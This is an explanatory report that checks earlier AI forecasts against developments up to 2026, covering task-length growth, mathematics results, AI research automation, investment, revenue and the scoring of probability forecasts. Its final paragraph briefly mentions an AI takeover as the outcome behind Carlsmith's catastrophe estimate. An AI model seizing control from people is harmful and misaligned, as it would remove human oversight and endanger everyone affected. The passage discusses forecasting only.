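AI was very good at some professional work and unreliable at other kinds. Wiblin reported in July that the best systems often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that the length of the tasks they could complete had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. METR no longer had enough hard tasks to measure these systems well. When AI has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, METR's rule of thumb is that it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. A second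 attempt therefore won't usually fix a failure.

Cotra reviewed her January predictions in August and found that progress had been fastest in mathematics. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. She saw no sign that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, so AGI had not arrived.

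By mid-2026, automation of AI research had begun but was far from complete. According to Anthropic, Claude was by then writing 80% of the company's code. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Both figures concern programming, which, Wiblin points out, takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. Choosing what to study and judging the results may take much longer to automate.

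Investment in AI has surged earlier than Davidson forecast. In his model, "wake-up", the start of the surge in spending, came around 2034. Wiblin estimates that the industry will invest about $600 billion in 2026.

The effect on total output is much smaller. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Wiblin, while Davidson valued the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks at about $10 trillion a year. Adding OpenAI's revenue still leaves a roughly hundredfold difference, though revenue understates what customers gain. World output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. This is only weak evidence against Davidson's growth report, which estimated the chance of explosive growth by 2100. Even his model based on the long historical record gave only a 10% chance that it would start by 2036.

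The forecasts for 2036 have ten years left, and even then the outcome will only favour some forecasters over others. In 2020, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%. If it arrives by then, a forecaster who said 50% will have given the outcome more than three times the probability she did. If it doesn't, she will have given the outcome 1.7 times the probability that forecaster did (85% against 50%).

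Davidson's semi-informative priors have already diverged from the other forecasts. His central method originally gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Because AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, it now gives about 4.6%, while people who follow AI closely have raised their estimates.

Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe by 2070 is the hardest to check. An AI takeover would show that the danger was real, but probably nobody would be able to score the forecast afterwards. Several more decades of safety would be only weak evidence against his estimate, which already makes that outcome likely. Shah wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that little empirical evidence had appeared on the chance of ruin, and he still considered 10% reasonable.
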